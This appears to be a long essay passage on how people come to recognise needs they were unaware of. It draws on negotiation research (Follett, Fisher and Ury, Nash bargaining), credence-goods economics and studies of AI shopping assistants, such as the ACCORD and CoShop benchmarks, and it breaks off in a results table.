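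Aspiration needs a target, however vague. If Mara suspects only that she is missing something, she can't aspire to it. Once she suspects she is missing company, she can join a choir before she enjoys it, perhaps because she has always wanted to sing better, and find out whether she comes to care about the people. This carries some risk, because aspirants tend to blame themselves for failing to enjoy things. If Mara blamed herself for every dull rehearsal, she might stay in the choir for years without admitting that it didn't meet her need.

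### Can changing aims be exploited?

Someone who knows that Mara's aims will change may be able to make money from her. Suppose she holds a contract for an office job that starts next month. On Monday, after a crowded weekend, she would rather work at home, so she pays a broker £100 to swap her contract for a home one. By Friday, after a quiet week, she would rather work in an office, so she pays another £100 to swap back. She now has the contract she started with and £200 less. Neither job has begun, so she gained nothing from holding the home contract. By both her Monday and Friday rankings, keeping the office contract and the £200 would have been better than this outcome.

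The stamp collector lost money because her preferences were circular. Mara's preferences are transitive on each day, but she loses money because they change between the first day and the second. If a rational agent can't be led into a foreseeable loss like this, it seems to follow that her aims can't change in ways she foresees.

One reply is that Mara should plan ahead. If she knows on Monday what she will want on Friday, she can reason backwards and see that she won't keep the home contract. She is then choosing between an office job and an office job with £200 less, so she refuses the first swap.

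Planning doesn't always prevent the loss, though. Suppose she already has the home contract on Monday, and her employer will let her change to the office on Friday for free. On Monday she regards that change as a mistake and doesn't trust herself to turn it down, so she pays £50 to have the offer withdrawn. She ends up with the home contract and £50 less. By both her rankings, it would be better to have the home contract and the £50, and she could have had both by turning down the offer on Friday.

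If she could resolve on Monday to refuse the offer, and keep to that, she would save the money. But any commitment favours the values a person has when she makes it. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Whether he should sign depends on whether he ought to trust his present values or his later ones. Mara faced the same question with her two contracts. It makes sense for her to pay for flexibility if she will later know more about what she needs, and for commitment if she will only be more easily tempted.

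Pettigrew also denies that being exploitable makes an agent irrational, and there is a good case for this. The broker could take £200 in the same way from two flatmates who shared a contract and took turns to decide. We would say that the flatmates had failed to cooperate, but we wouldn't think that either had irrational preferences. If a person whose values change is like a group, her losses give her a reason to organise her choices better, but don't show that she was wrong to want what she wanted on either day.

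Another reply is that changing a plan after learning something new isn't inconsistent. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) requires an agent's plans to be consistent looking forward but not looking back. When she becomes aware of something new, she may change her plan and still think the old one was right given what she was aware of then. Suppose Mara pays £100 for the home contract, then unexpectedly learns that she needs company and pays £100 to return to the office. She has lost as much as before, but nobody who knew only what she knew on Monday could have counted on taking her money. If the broker already knew about her need, he profited from her ignorance.

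This reply doesn't cover changes that Mara can foresee. But if she expects to prefer the office on Friday because she will know more by then, she has a reason to prefer it on Monday and decline the first swap. Steele and Stefánsson rely on this idea to defend a more general version of their principle. They argue that an agent who didn't align her present preferences with those she expects to have when she is more aware could face a sure loss over a series of choices. So the argument from exploitation doesn't count against agents who expect to learn and take account of this in advance. It does apply to foreseeable changes that the agent doesn't regard as learning, such as Mara's regular swing between Monday and Friday.

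She may not be able to tell in advance which kind of change is coming. A contract with a month's notice would help, if she could withdraw her notice before the month was up. If she resigned because of a quiet week, she would probably change her mind by the following Monday, but if she needed company, she would probably still want to leave at the end of the month.

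## How negotiation brings unrecognised needs to light

If Mara gives notice, her employer will probably ask what would make her stay, and she may not know until they start arguing about it. The management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, thought conflict could be useful in this way. She used "conflict" to mean any difference of opinions or interests, and she wanted people to use it as engineers use the friction between a belt and a pulley.

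### Follett's three ways of dealing with conflict

The first way to deal with conflict is domination, in which one side wins. Follett thought this was easy but seldom worked for long. The second is compromise, in which each side gives something up for the sake of peace. She objected that people who give up part of what they want will eventually try to get it, so the conflict comes back in another form.

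Follett preferred a third way, integration, in which both sides get what they want. In a small room in the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her, while the other reader wanted more air and didn't mind which window it came through. If they had compromised by opening the first window halfway, she would still have been in a draught and he would have had less air.

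Compromise also encourages people to hide what they want. Follett describes a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned eight or nine dollars a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Negotiators who expect to be bargained down ask for more than they hope to get, so the employers didn't know what the women thought they should earn.

Follett therefore advised employers to look for the real demand behind the stated one. She added that people sometimes hide their motive deliberately and are sometimes unaware of it. Her first rule, to put your cards on the table, deals only with deliberate hiding. Mara could have been completely honest in her first month at home without mentioning a need for company.

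Follett's idea of revaluation, from the same paper, is more useful here. She argues that people rarely examine a desire until another one gets in its way. When two parties set out their desires side by side, each has to compare them and may find that some matter less than expected and others more. On this view, both come to want something slightly different, so they can agree without either really giving in. For example, if Mara's employer asked her to give up some days at home, she might realise that she would miss the quiet mornings but not the lunches alone.

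The two readers in the library didn't need to revalue their desires, because each could have said straight away why they wanted the window open or shut. Follett thought that uncovering hidden motives mattered just as much in conflicts between classes and nations, and later writers have made similar claims about public deliberation over needs. But her account of revaluation is a psychological claim that needs testing, and she supports it only with illustrations.

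### Positions and interests

Roger Fisher and William Ury made the library story famous in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. In their version, a librarian asks two men why one wants a window open and the other wants it shut, then opens a window in the next room. Fisher and Ury thank Mary Parker Follett for "the story of two men quarrelling in a library" in an acknowledgement quoted in Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021).

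Fisher and Ury use the story to distinguish positions from interests. A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the reason they want it. Mara's position might be that she must have three days a week at home, and her interests might be quiet and a shorter commute. Several positions can serve the same interest, so two parties whose positions conflict may still find an agreement that suits both. Even a selfish negotiator benefits from knowing the other party's interests. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* explains that if you know why someone insists on something, you can look for a way to satisfy them that also gets you what you need.

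The librarian's question works only if the person knows the answer. When Mara accepted the home job, she would have said she wanted quiet, which was true but left out something she needed.

### What a recognised need does to a bargain

Suppose Mara and her employer are deciding how to divide her five-day week between home and the office. Each day at home is worth 2 points to her and nothing to her employer, and each day in the office is worth 2 points to her employer and nothing to her. The total is always 10, so one side can gain only what the other loses. They settle on 2.5 days of each, which gives each side 5 points.

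This is also the answer given by the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises

(Mara's payoff − her payoff without a deal) × (employer's payoff − its payoff without a deal).

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other available agreement may be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Changing the zero or unit of either party's utility function must not change the agreement, so the two functions don't need a common scale. Removing agreements the rule would not have selected must not change which one it selects. If both sides get 0 without a deal, the product is largest at 5 × 5 = 25.

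Mara then recognises that she needs company. Ordinary office days don't provide much, because her colleagues come in on different days. A team day, when everyone comes in together, would be worth 4 to her. Arranging it would reduce the day's value to her employer from the usual 2 to 1. The table compares four contracts, with Mara's payoff first in each pair.

| Contract | First payoffs | Product | Payoffs after recognition | Product |
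|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 home days, no team day | 5 and 5 | 25 | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| 2.5 home days, one team day | 5 and 4 | 20 | 9 and 4 | 36 |
| 1.5 home days, one team day | 3 and 6 | 18 | 7 and 6 | 42 |
| 1.25 home days, one team day | 2.5 and 6.5 | 16.25 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 42.25 |

Giving up one of her home days in return for the team day raises Mara's payoff from 5 to 7 and her employer's from 5 to 6. The Nash solution for the new payoffs is very close to this, with 1.25 home days and a payoff of 6.5 for each of them.

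Nobody could have found either contract by applying the Nash solution to the first payoffs. If neither side had thought of a team day, it would not have been among the available agreements. Even if someone had suggested it, it would have counted in the first payoffs as an office day on which the employer wastes 1, because Mara gave no value to having company. Any rule that rejects wasteful agreements would have rejected it. A better formula wouldn't have helped, because the payoffs themselves were wrong.

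The two sides also have to negotiate the home days and the team day together. On its own, the team day would leave the employer worse off by 1, so the employer would refuse it. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2025), a laboratory study of bargaining over several issues, similarly found that good agreements depended on being able to make deals on bundles, although people often traded the right set of issues even without full information.

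If company would always have been worth 4 to Mara, the first contract left her and her employer with a combined 3 less than they could have had. If she came to value it only later, that contract was the best available when they made it.

### Assuming that the other side wants the opposite

Negotiators also miss good agreements because they misjudge each other. They often assume that anything good for one side must be bad for the other, which researchers call a fixed-pie perception. According to Pietroni et al. (2008), people who don't know what the other side wants tend to assume it wants the same things they do and values them the same way.

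Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people entered a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many realised their mistake, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who did so early earned more than those who did so late.

Some negotiators don't even notice when they want the same thing as the other side. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues. Both parties wanted exactly the same outcome on two of them, but 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Others did agree on it but believed they had beaten the other side. Bazerman also gives the example of a company that wants to train its employees to do more kinds of work, while the employees want the training for job security. The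 employees may ask for less training than they want because they assume that management will object.

A different mistake is to overlook that the parties care about different issues. Thompson and Hastie found that people who made one of these mistakes were no more likely to make the other. In *Playing it safe*, Schauer, Majer and colleagues (2026) give an example with two issues. If the parties meet halfway on both, each gets 24 points on the issue it cares about more and 12 on the other, or 36 in total. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more and gives way on the other, each gets 40 and 4, or 44 in total.

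Negotiators often reach agreements that leave both sides worse off than they need to be. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments that found such agreements. It adds that people sometimes settle for them even when they realise that their interests are compatible, so better information about the other side isn't always enough to prevent them.

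Some conditions make these mistakes less likely. In *They saw a negotiation*, observers with no stake in the outcome noticed compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. *Unfixing the fixed-pie* (2000) describes two experiments in which some people had to account for how they negotiated. They became less attached to the fixed-pie assumption, even when the researchers controlled for how much information the two sides exchanged, which suggests that they made better use of what they heard. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020) found across three studies that people negotiating with several parties started with weaker fixed-pie perceptions than people negotiating with one.

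In Mara's first negotiation, by contrast, her interests and her employer's really were opposed on the payoffs they both had in mind. If they had shown each other those payoffs on the first day, neither would have misjudged the other, and they would still have settled for 5 each.

### Not knowing one's own interests

Most negotiation experiments can't show whether people discover their own needs, because the researchers tell each participant how many points every outcome is worth. Schauer and colleagues re-examined 581 studies and screened 6,608 articles, looking for experiments on trading one issue against another when the outcomes are uncertain. They found only four that tested the effects of this uncertainty.

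They then ran three experiments with 502 people. When outcomes were uncertain, negotiators paid less attention to differences in priorities and reached more compromises, even when no trade would have reduced the uncertainty. Mara was in a harder position than the participants, who still knew what each outcome would be worth if it happened. But if uncertainty generally makes people compromise, someone who is unsure what she needs may be especially likely to settle for 2.5 days of each.

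Movius and Wilson (2011), in *How We Feel about the Deal*, argue that negotiators should expect not to know all their own interests in advance. They doubt the value of asking people why they want something, as Fisher and Ury recommend, because people can sincerely give the wrong reason. In one experiment they cite, people judged the quality of four pairs of tights laid out in a row. They preferred the pair they saw last and gave various reasons for their choice, although all four were identical. If Mara's employer asked why she wanted to work at home, she too might give a plausible but wrong reason.

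Movius and Wilson think a stated reason is more reliable when it refers to something outside the person's own tastes. A child who wants a toy because it is cool may soon lose interest, but one who needs it to join a group has a reason that others can check. Mara's need for company is partly checkable too, since she could record how she sleeps after days with and without colleagues.

They also recommend considering whole packages before deciding how much each part matters. A car buyer might think fuel economy matters most, then test-drive a car with leather seats and a good stereo and change her mind. She may like the combination more than she would have predicted from the two features separately. In a negotiation, some interests may become clear only when the other side proposes a package. Mara may never have thought about lunch with her colleagues until her employer offered a contract that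 included it.

This is sensible advice, but Movius and Wilson base much of it on research outside negotiation, and they call for more studies that follow negotiators' interests over time. If people learn as the thirsty rats did, reading about a team day in a draft contract may teach Mara less than attending one. She took months to learn about herself, much longer than the minutes negotiators tend to need to learn about each other.

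The parties can allow for this by reopening the agreement later. Bazerman recommends a procedure devised by the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa, in which the parties reach a deal and then ask a third party to look for a better one. Either side can reject the new proposal and keep the original deal. If Mara and her employer did this after three months, she would have some experience of the job, and neither would risk losing what they already had.

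But people don't always welcome such improvements. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reports that only 20.8% of negotiators would accept changes that a computer system proposed after they had settled. The changes would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, judging by the preferences the negotiators had stated beforehand. The paper also cites Rudolf Vetschera's analysis of thousands of online negotiations, in which about a quarter of negotiators didn't act in line with the utility functions they had given at the start. Their preferences may have changed as they negotiated, or they may have described their preferences badly in the first place.

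*Dynamic Valuation* (Neale, Ross and Curhan, 2002) provides more direct evidence that negotiating can change preferences. Participants played a student or a financial aid officer and exchanged proposals for a student loan. They came to like proposals more after making or accepting them. Those playing the officer also liked proposals less after receiving them from the student, but those playing the student showed no such reaction.

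This partly supports Follett, since people did revalue what was on offer. But they seem to have done so because of who proposed it or because they had agreed to it, and neither is much evidence of what they need. If Mara became fond of the team day because it was her idea, she might have become just as fond of anything else she proposed. But if she needs company, the team day should help her sleep even if her employer suggested it.

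Suspicion could also stop Mara from recognising a need that the other side points out. Bazerman reports a study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans about an arms reduction proposal. When they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, but only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union when they attributed it to President Reagan. Mara might likewise dismiss a team day as a trick to get her back into the office.

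### When admitting a need is costly

Recognising a need can weaken a person's bargaining position. In *Embracing Complexity*, Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2023) describe a good alternative to the deal as one of the greatest sources of power in a negotiation. A small supplier selling to a large retailer may have few other customers and therefore have to accept worse terms. A person who discovers that she needs what the other side offers may find that her alternatives are worse than she thought.

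So far, neither Mara nor her employer has had a fallback. Suppose instead that each has one worth 3: she could freelance alone at home, and her employer could hire someone else. Under the Nash solution, each side here gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds, so the first contract still gives them 5 each. Once Mara recognises her need for company, freelancing alone is worth only 1 to her. If her employer finds this out and they don't add a team day, the deal adds 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, and she gets 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 5.

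But Mara could reveal two things, and they have different effects. One is that she would value a team day, and the other is that she would be miserable freelancing. The table shows her payoff, assuming her employer believes freelancing is worth 3 to her unless she reveals otherwise.

| | Employer doesn't know she dislikes freelancing | Employer knows |
|---|---|---|
| No team day | 5 | 4 |
| Team day added | 6.5 | 5.5 |

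She does best if she asks for the team day and says nothing about freelancing. Her employer might guess that she probably wouldn't enjoy working alone, since she values company so highly. Even then she gets 5.5, which is more than she would get by keeping quiet about both. Revealing both facts would leave her with less than 5 only if her fallback were worth less than 0.

This depends on the two sides sharing the gains as Nash's rule requires. An employer who could make a final offer might give Mara the team day and no home days. She would accept, because that is worth 4 to her and freelancing is worth less. But an employer with that much power could already have pushed her down to about 3 in the original negotiation, so the employer's power harms her more than the disclosure does. David Lax and James Sebenius described the general problem in 1986 as a tension between creating joint gains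 and claiming a share of them, and Movius (2008) discusses it in *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training*.

When trust is low, Bazerman advises people to share only some information, by talking about the trades they would make and presenting several offers at once that are equally good for them. Mara could offer to take either 3.5 home days without a team day, or 1.5 home days with one. Both are worth 7 to her, but her employer would get 3 from the first and 6 from the second. The employer's choice would lead them to the better contract without Mara having to explain how badly she sleeps. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes offers that cover several issues as a way for negotiators who don't trust each other to reach joint gains.

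Being open about interests doesn't require giving in. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that negotiators who cared about both sides' results solved more problems and achieved more together than selfish ones, but not when they were too willing to yield. Mara should therefore insist on getting company while staying flexible about how.

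Recognising the need may still weaken Mara's bargaining position, even if she tells nobody. Boothby and colleagues report that just imagining an attractive alternative can help people negotiate a better deal, so Mara may have bargained more confidently when she believed she would be happy freelancing. They also point out that negotiating with your boss differs from negotiating with a worse outside option in a laboratory, where the participants are usually strangers.

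Staying unaware of the need would not protect her, because her employer might notice it first. The employer could then demand a concession in return for the team day while hiding how little the day cost to arrange, much as some sellers exploit buyers who don't know what they need.

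## When someone else sees the need first

Mara's employer would notice her need for company only by chance. But mechanics and doctors expect to know more about their customers' needs than the customers do, because diagnosis is part of what they sell. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, even after the sale. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to Phillip Nelson's older classification, in which buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it.

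### Cheating a buyer who doesn't know what he needs

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to two faults and two repairs. Suppose Tom's car won't start, and the fault is equally likely to be minor or major. A cheap repair costs the garage £200 and fixes only the minor fault. An expensive repair costs the garage £600 and fixes either. A working car is worth £1,000 to Tom and a broken one nothing.

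| | Car has the minor fault | Car has the major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Garage does the cheap repair | Car works | Car doesn't work |
| Garage does the expensive repair | Car works | Car works |

The garage undertreats Tom if it does the cheap repair when he needs the expensive one. It overtreats him, wasting £400, if it replaces the engine when the car only needs oil. It overcharges him if it does the cheap repair he needs but bills him for the expensive one. Overcharging wastes nothing at the time, because the money only moves from Tom to the garage, but the high bill may lead him to put off his next repair.

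Tom learns very little from experience about what he needed. A thirsty rat could find out what a drink was worth by tasting it, but Tom's car runs equally well whether or not the new engine was necessary. He finds out what he needed only if the garage repairs too little.

Some evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. But doctors' families might differ from other people in how much surgery they need. Toshiaki Iizuka dealt with this problem better in a study of Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. Iizuka found that prescriptions responded to the profit on each drug even after allowing for patients' health.

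### How liability and verifiability change the garage's incentives

Suppose Tom and the garage would each gain £160 if they made no deal, because he could sell the car for scrap and the garage could take other work. If no rules apply, the garage does best by doing the cheap repair and charging for the expensive one. The car then has an even chance of working, so the repair is worth £500 to Tom on average and he will pay at most £340. The garage would make only £140 at that price, so it turns him away. An honest repair would have cost £400 on average and produced a car worth £1,000.

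Under a liability rule, the garage must fix the car. It does the cheapest repair that works but bills Tom for the expensive one. Tom expects this, so he looks only at the higher price. If that price is £700, he gains £300 and the garage makes £300 on average.

Verifiability means Tom can check which repair the garage did, perhaps by asking for the old part. The garage can no longer overcharge him, but it can choose whichever repair earns it more. The table shows what happens at three pairs of prices if no liability rule protects him.

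| Price of cheap and expensive repair | Garage's profit on each | What the garage does | Tom's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 and £800 | £300 and £200 | Always the cheap repair | £0 |
| £500 and £900 | £300 and £300 | Whichever he needs | £300 |
| £500 and £1,000 | £300 and £400 | Always the expensive repair | £0 |

Only the middle pair gives the garage no reason to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest. Customers can work out a garage's incentives from its prices, so in theory they avoid the other two pairs, which leads garages to charge the same markup on both repairs. Mechanics who set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate may come close to equal markups.

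The theory therefore predicts that either rule alone is enough. It also assumes that customers are alike and stay with the garage that made the diagnosis. If a second opinion is cheap, the single price of £700 may not last. A rival could offer only the cheap repair, for £400, and attract everyone with a minor fault. The first garage would be left with the expensive repairs and have to raise its price, and some customers would pay for two diagnoses.

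### What sellers did in the laboratory and on the road

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions with 936 students. A successful treatment was worth 10 points, the two treatments cost 2 and 6 points, and refusing to trade was worth 1.6 points. These are the figures in Tom's example divided by 100. Sellers set their prices, buyers decided whether to trade, and sellers then learned what each buyer needed. Each group of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds. The table shows the results when buyers could neither identify sellers nor choose between them.

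| | Neither rule | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment when buyers needed the expensive treatment | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Buyers' average profit in points | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

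Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. One reason is that sellers rarely charged equal markups. When only verifiability applied, their most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave them a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. With an honest seller, these prices would have divided the gains equally between buyer and seller, and many buyers accepted them. Without liability, buyers earned less than the 1.6 points they would have had by refusing every offer.

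Even with neither rule in force, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. Many buyers met an honest seller or needed only the cheap treatment, which may have made it harder for them to learn. Buyers who had just received too little treatment traded again in the next round 32% of the time, compared with 57% for those whose treatment had worked.

Competition didn't solve the problem either. It reduced prices by about two points, and when neither rule was in force, it raised the share of buyers who traded to 73%. But sellers undertreated 73% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment, and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. When buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment didn't fall.

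In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues studied cheating outside the laboratory by sending passengers on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a manipulated bill. A passenger's apparent wealth seemed to make no difference. In a later taxi experiment by Sutter and others, passengers who mentioned that their employer would cover the fare were about 13% more likely to pay too much.

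The Athens drivers cheated passengers in the way each passenger was least able to detect, which supports the theory. However, the passengers knew where they wanted to go, just not how to get there. Buyers in the laboratory also knew they had a problem, and even knew the chance that it was serious. Both experiments are therefore better evidence about people who know they need help than about people like Mara, who had no idea anything was missing.

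### Whether to tell someone what she hasn't thought of

Tom knows that he doesn't know which repair his car needs, so he can ask for a warranty or a second opinion. Mara didn't know there was anything to ask about. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses a definition that separates these cases. A person is unaware of something if she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it, so nobody can know of any particular thing that she is unaware of it.

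Unawareness changes what people can infer from missing information. A used-car seller with a good inspection report will show it to buyers, so buyers take a missing report as a bad sign. Sellers with average reports then have to show theirs too, or buyers will assume the worst. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) mentions earlier work in which this argument fails because some buyers have never heard of inspection reports and so can't conclude anything from not seeing one. It also mentions a model in which an insurer has reason to tell customers about some risks and say nothing about others.

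Their own model concerns a client who must decide what to offer a better-informed contractor. In a simplified version with a single job, a professor values having her house remodelled at £12,000 and makes offers in whole thousands. She thinks the builder's costs are equally likely to be just under £2,000 or just under £4,000. Any builder would accept £4,000, which would leave her £8,000. An offer of £2,000 would leave her £10,000 if accepted, but it would be accepted only half the time, so she offers £4,000.

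She has never heard that old houses sometimes need rewiring first, which raises the cost to just under £6,000. A builder who faces that cost would refuse £4,000, so he has a reason to tell her. If she then thinks the three costs equally likely, her best offer is £6,000. Builders with lower costs would also be glad to receive £6,000, so they too have a reason to tell her that rewiring is sometimes necessary, even if they know this house doesn't need it.

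Now suppose the work is worth only £9,000 to her. She knows it might cost just under £4,000 or just under £6,000, but she hasn't heard of a new method that would bring the cost below £2,000. She offers £6,000. If a builder told her about the method and she thought all three costs equally likely, she would reduce her offer to £4,000. No builder gains by telling her, even a builder who uses the method.

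Francetich and Schipper reach similar conclusions in a fuller model, where the client offers a menu of quantities and payments. She revises her beliefs by reverse Bayesianism, but she can also rule out some costs by considering which contractors would have told her. Contractors with costs she hasn't thought of always speak up if those costs are higher than the ones she knows about, but nobody speaks up if they are lower. With more than three possible costs, some cheaper contractors may prefer to keep quiet about higher ones, because the client may stop offering a contract that suits these cheaper contractors once she starts thinking about expensive ones.

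If sellers behave this way, someone who relies on them to point out needs she has overlooked will hear more about expensive needs than about cheap ways of meeting them. Mara might do better with her employer. The contract that met her need also benefited the employer, so it had a reason to mention her need for company. A shop selling her headphones for her home office would have had no such reason.

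### Assistants that learn a goal by watching

Researchers who design software assistants often assume that the user already knows what she wants. In an assistance game, a human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what determines it. The machine has to infer this from what she does.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study an assistance game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. For example, the assistant might learn over time to silence Mara's phone when she opens a report.

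There are methods that the human and the assistant can follow separately. With them, the pair's average reward over many rounds approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. There is also a proof that no fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

Mara doesn't fit the model, because she can't see the preference on which the reward depends. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an even chance that she needs company. It assumes that if she did, she would choose to spend a day alone only 10% of the time, and that otherwise she would do so 90% of the time. After she has chosen two days alone, Bayes's rule gives

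P(she needs company) = (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.01.

The assistant is now almost certain that Mara doesn't need company, and it might decline her weekly meeting to help her. But if she doesn't know about the need, she would choose to be alone 90% of the time whether or not she has it. Her choices are then no evidence either way, and the assistant should have kept its probability at 0.5. By declining the meeting, it also takes away an experience from which she might have learned that she needs company.

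An assistant could avoid this mistake by treating Mara as someone who is still learning and giving more weight to how things turn out than to what she chooses. Suppose her chance of sleeping well after a meeting is 0.8 if she needs company and 0.4 if she doesn't. If she slept well after each of three meetings, the probability that she needs company would rise from 0.5 to 0.89. The assistant would also have a reason to encourage her to attend meetings, even when she expects to dislike them. But it would need to know which outcomes matter, and her sleep might improve for other reasons.

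The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe sees the rewards. If it could infer nothing from Mara's actions, it could still learn which response works best on average, but it couldn't tell on which days she needed something different.

They also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so Mara's preferences can change, but not because of anything she or the assistant does. They prove that if each preference can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on learning to give the best help. Their proof allows preferences to change in the most unhelpful way possible, and Mara isn't trying to confuse anyone, so an assistant might do better with her. But guarantees that require preferences to be fixed in advance don't cover a person who comes to value company because an assistant kept arranging it.

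### Preferences that no question can elicit

*ACCORD* (2026), a test of assistants for online shopping and travel booking, includes preferences that an assistant won't uncover by asking customers what they want. A simulated customer looking for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates. She has nothing to add when the assistant asks what else she wants, but when it mentions a shoe with a carbon-fibre plate, she realises that she wants one. *ACCORD* calls this a triggered preference. Another customer realises that he needs checked luggage only when the assistant shows him a flight that includes it, which is closer to recognising a relative need.

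The other three kinds of preference are already in the customer's mind. She may have a firm requirement that she hasn't mentioned, such as her shoe size. She may have a flexible preference, which she will give up if necessary. Or she may want something unavailable, and the assistant then has to find out what she would accept instead.

The test has 100 shopping scenarios, averaging about five preferences each, and 100 travel scenarios, averaging about eleven. Another language model plays the customer, following a script. It is instructed to reveal a triggered preference only if the assistant mentions the relevant feature.

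The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among these models when they completed the task. A score of 1 means every preference of that kind was satisfied.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but not mentioned | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
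| Unavailable | 0.61 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09 to 0.23 | 0.38 to 0.66 |

Flexible preferences have high scores partly because an assistant gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. Triggered preferences were clearly the hardest in shopping, where the assistants often said only two or three things to the customer in a whole conversation, so they had few chances to mention the right feature.

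*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both settings, but the travel scores don't fully support this. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on triggered preferences than on unavailable ones, and GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both. Luck may have helped, because each travel scenario has one option that satisfies everything, among about 14 for each booking, and an assistant could choose it without uncovering the triggered preference. The shopping test has over a million products, which makes a lucky choice less likely.

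The researchers also told the assistants to consider, before each step, whether they were uncertain about what the customer wanted. This didn't help consistently. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%. A model that is uncertain about the customer's preferences may ask about them, which doesn't work if the customer hasn't formed them yet.

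All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores don't show what the best assistants can do now. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the model. A customer can't name a feature she has never heard of, whatever the assistant asks about her preferences, so the assistant has to bring it up.

### Teaching people enough to answer

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes a model of how an assistant might recognise a need before the user does. Suppose someone asks for hiking boots and mentions her size, budget and favourite colour. She has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground she can safely walk on. She can't say what depth she wants, and she may not recognise the right boots if they are on the assistant's list.

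Their model, CoPref, describes a user by the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. It adapts Nelson's and Darby and Karni's categories by applying them to single features instead of whole products. She can state her preference on a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an experience feature, she has to see examples. For a credence feature, she needs an explanation. After each message from the assistant,

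new set = old set + features the message mentions in a way that suits their type.

If lug depth were a credence feature for her, a question about it would add nothing, but a sentence explaining why lug depth matters would add it. Examples and explanations can also add search features.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing the examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of difficult ones.

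This is good evidence that a question alone is often not enough. It is weaker evidence that examples and explanations reveal what people need, because the researchers counted any preference a participant wrote down. Someone who has just read about two kinds of wool may feel she ought to prefer one.

They then built a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user represents a real person in an existing dataset, and the target is something that person bought or rated highly. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user chooses one, judging only by the features she has formed a preference about. The table shows how often users chose the target.

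| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

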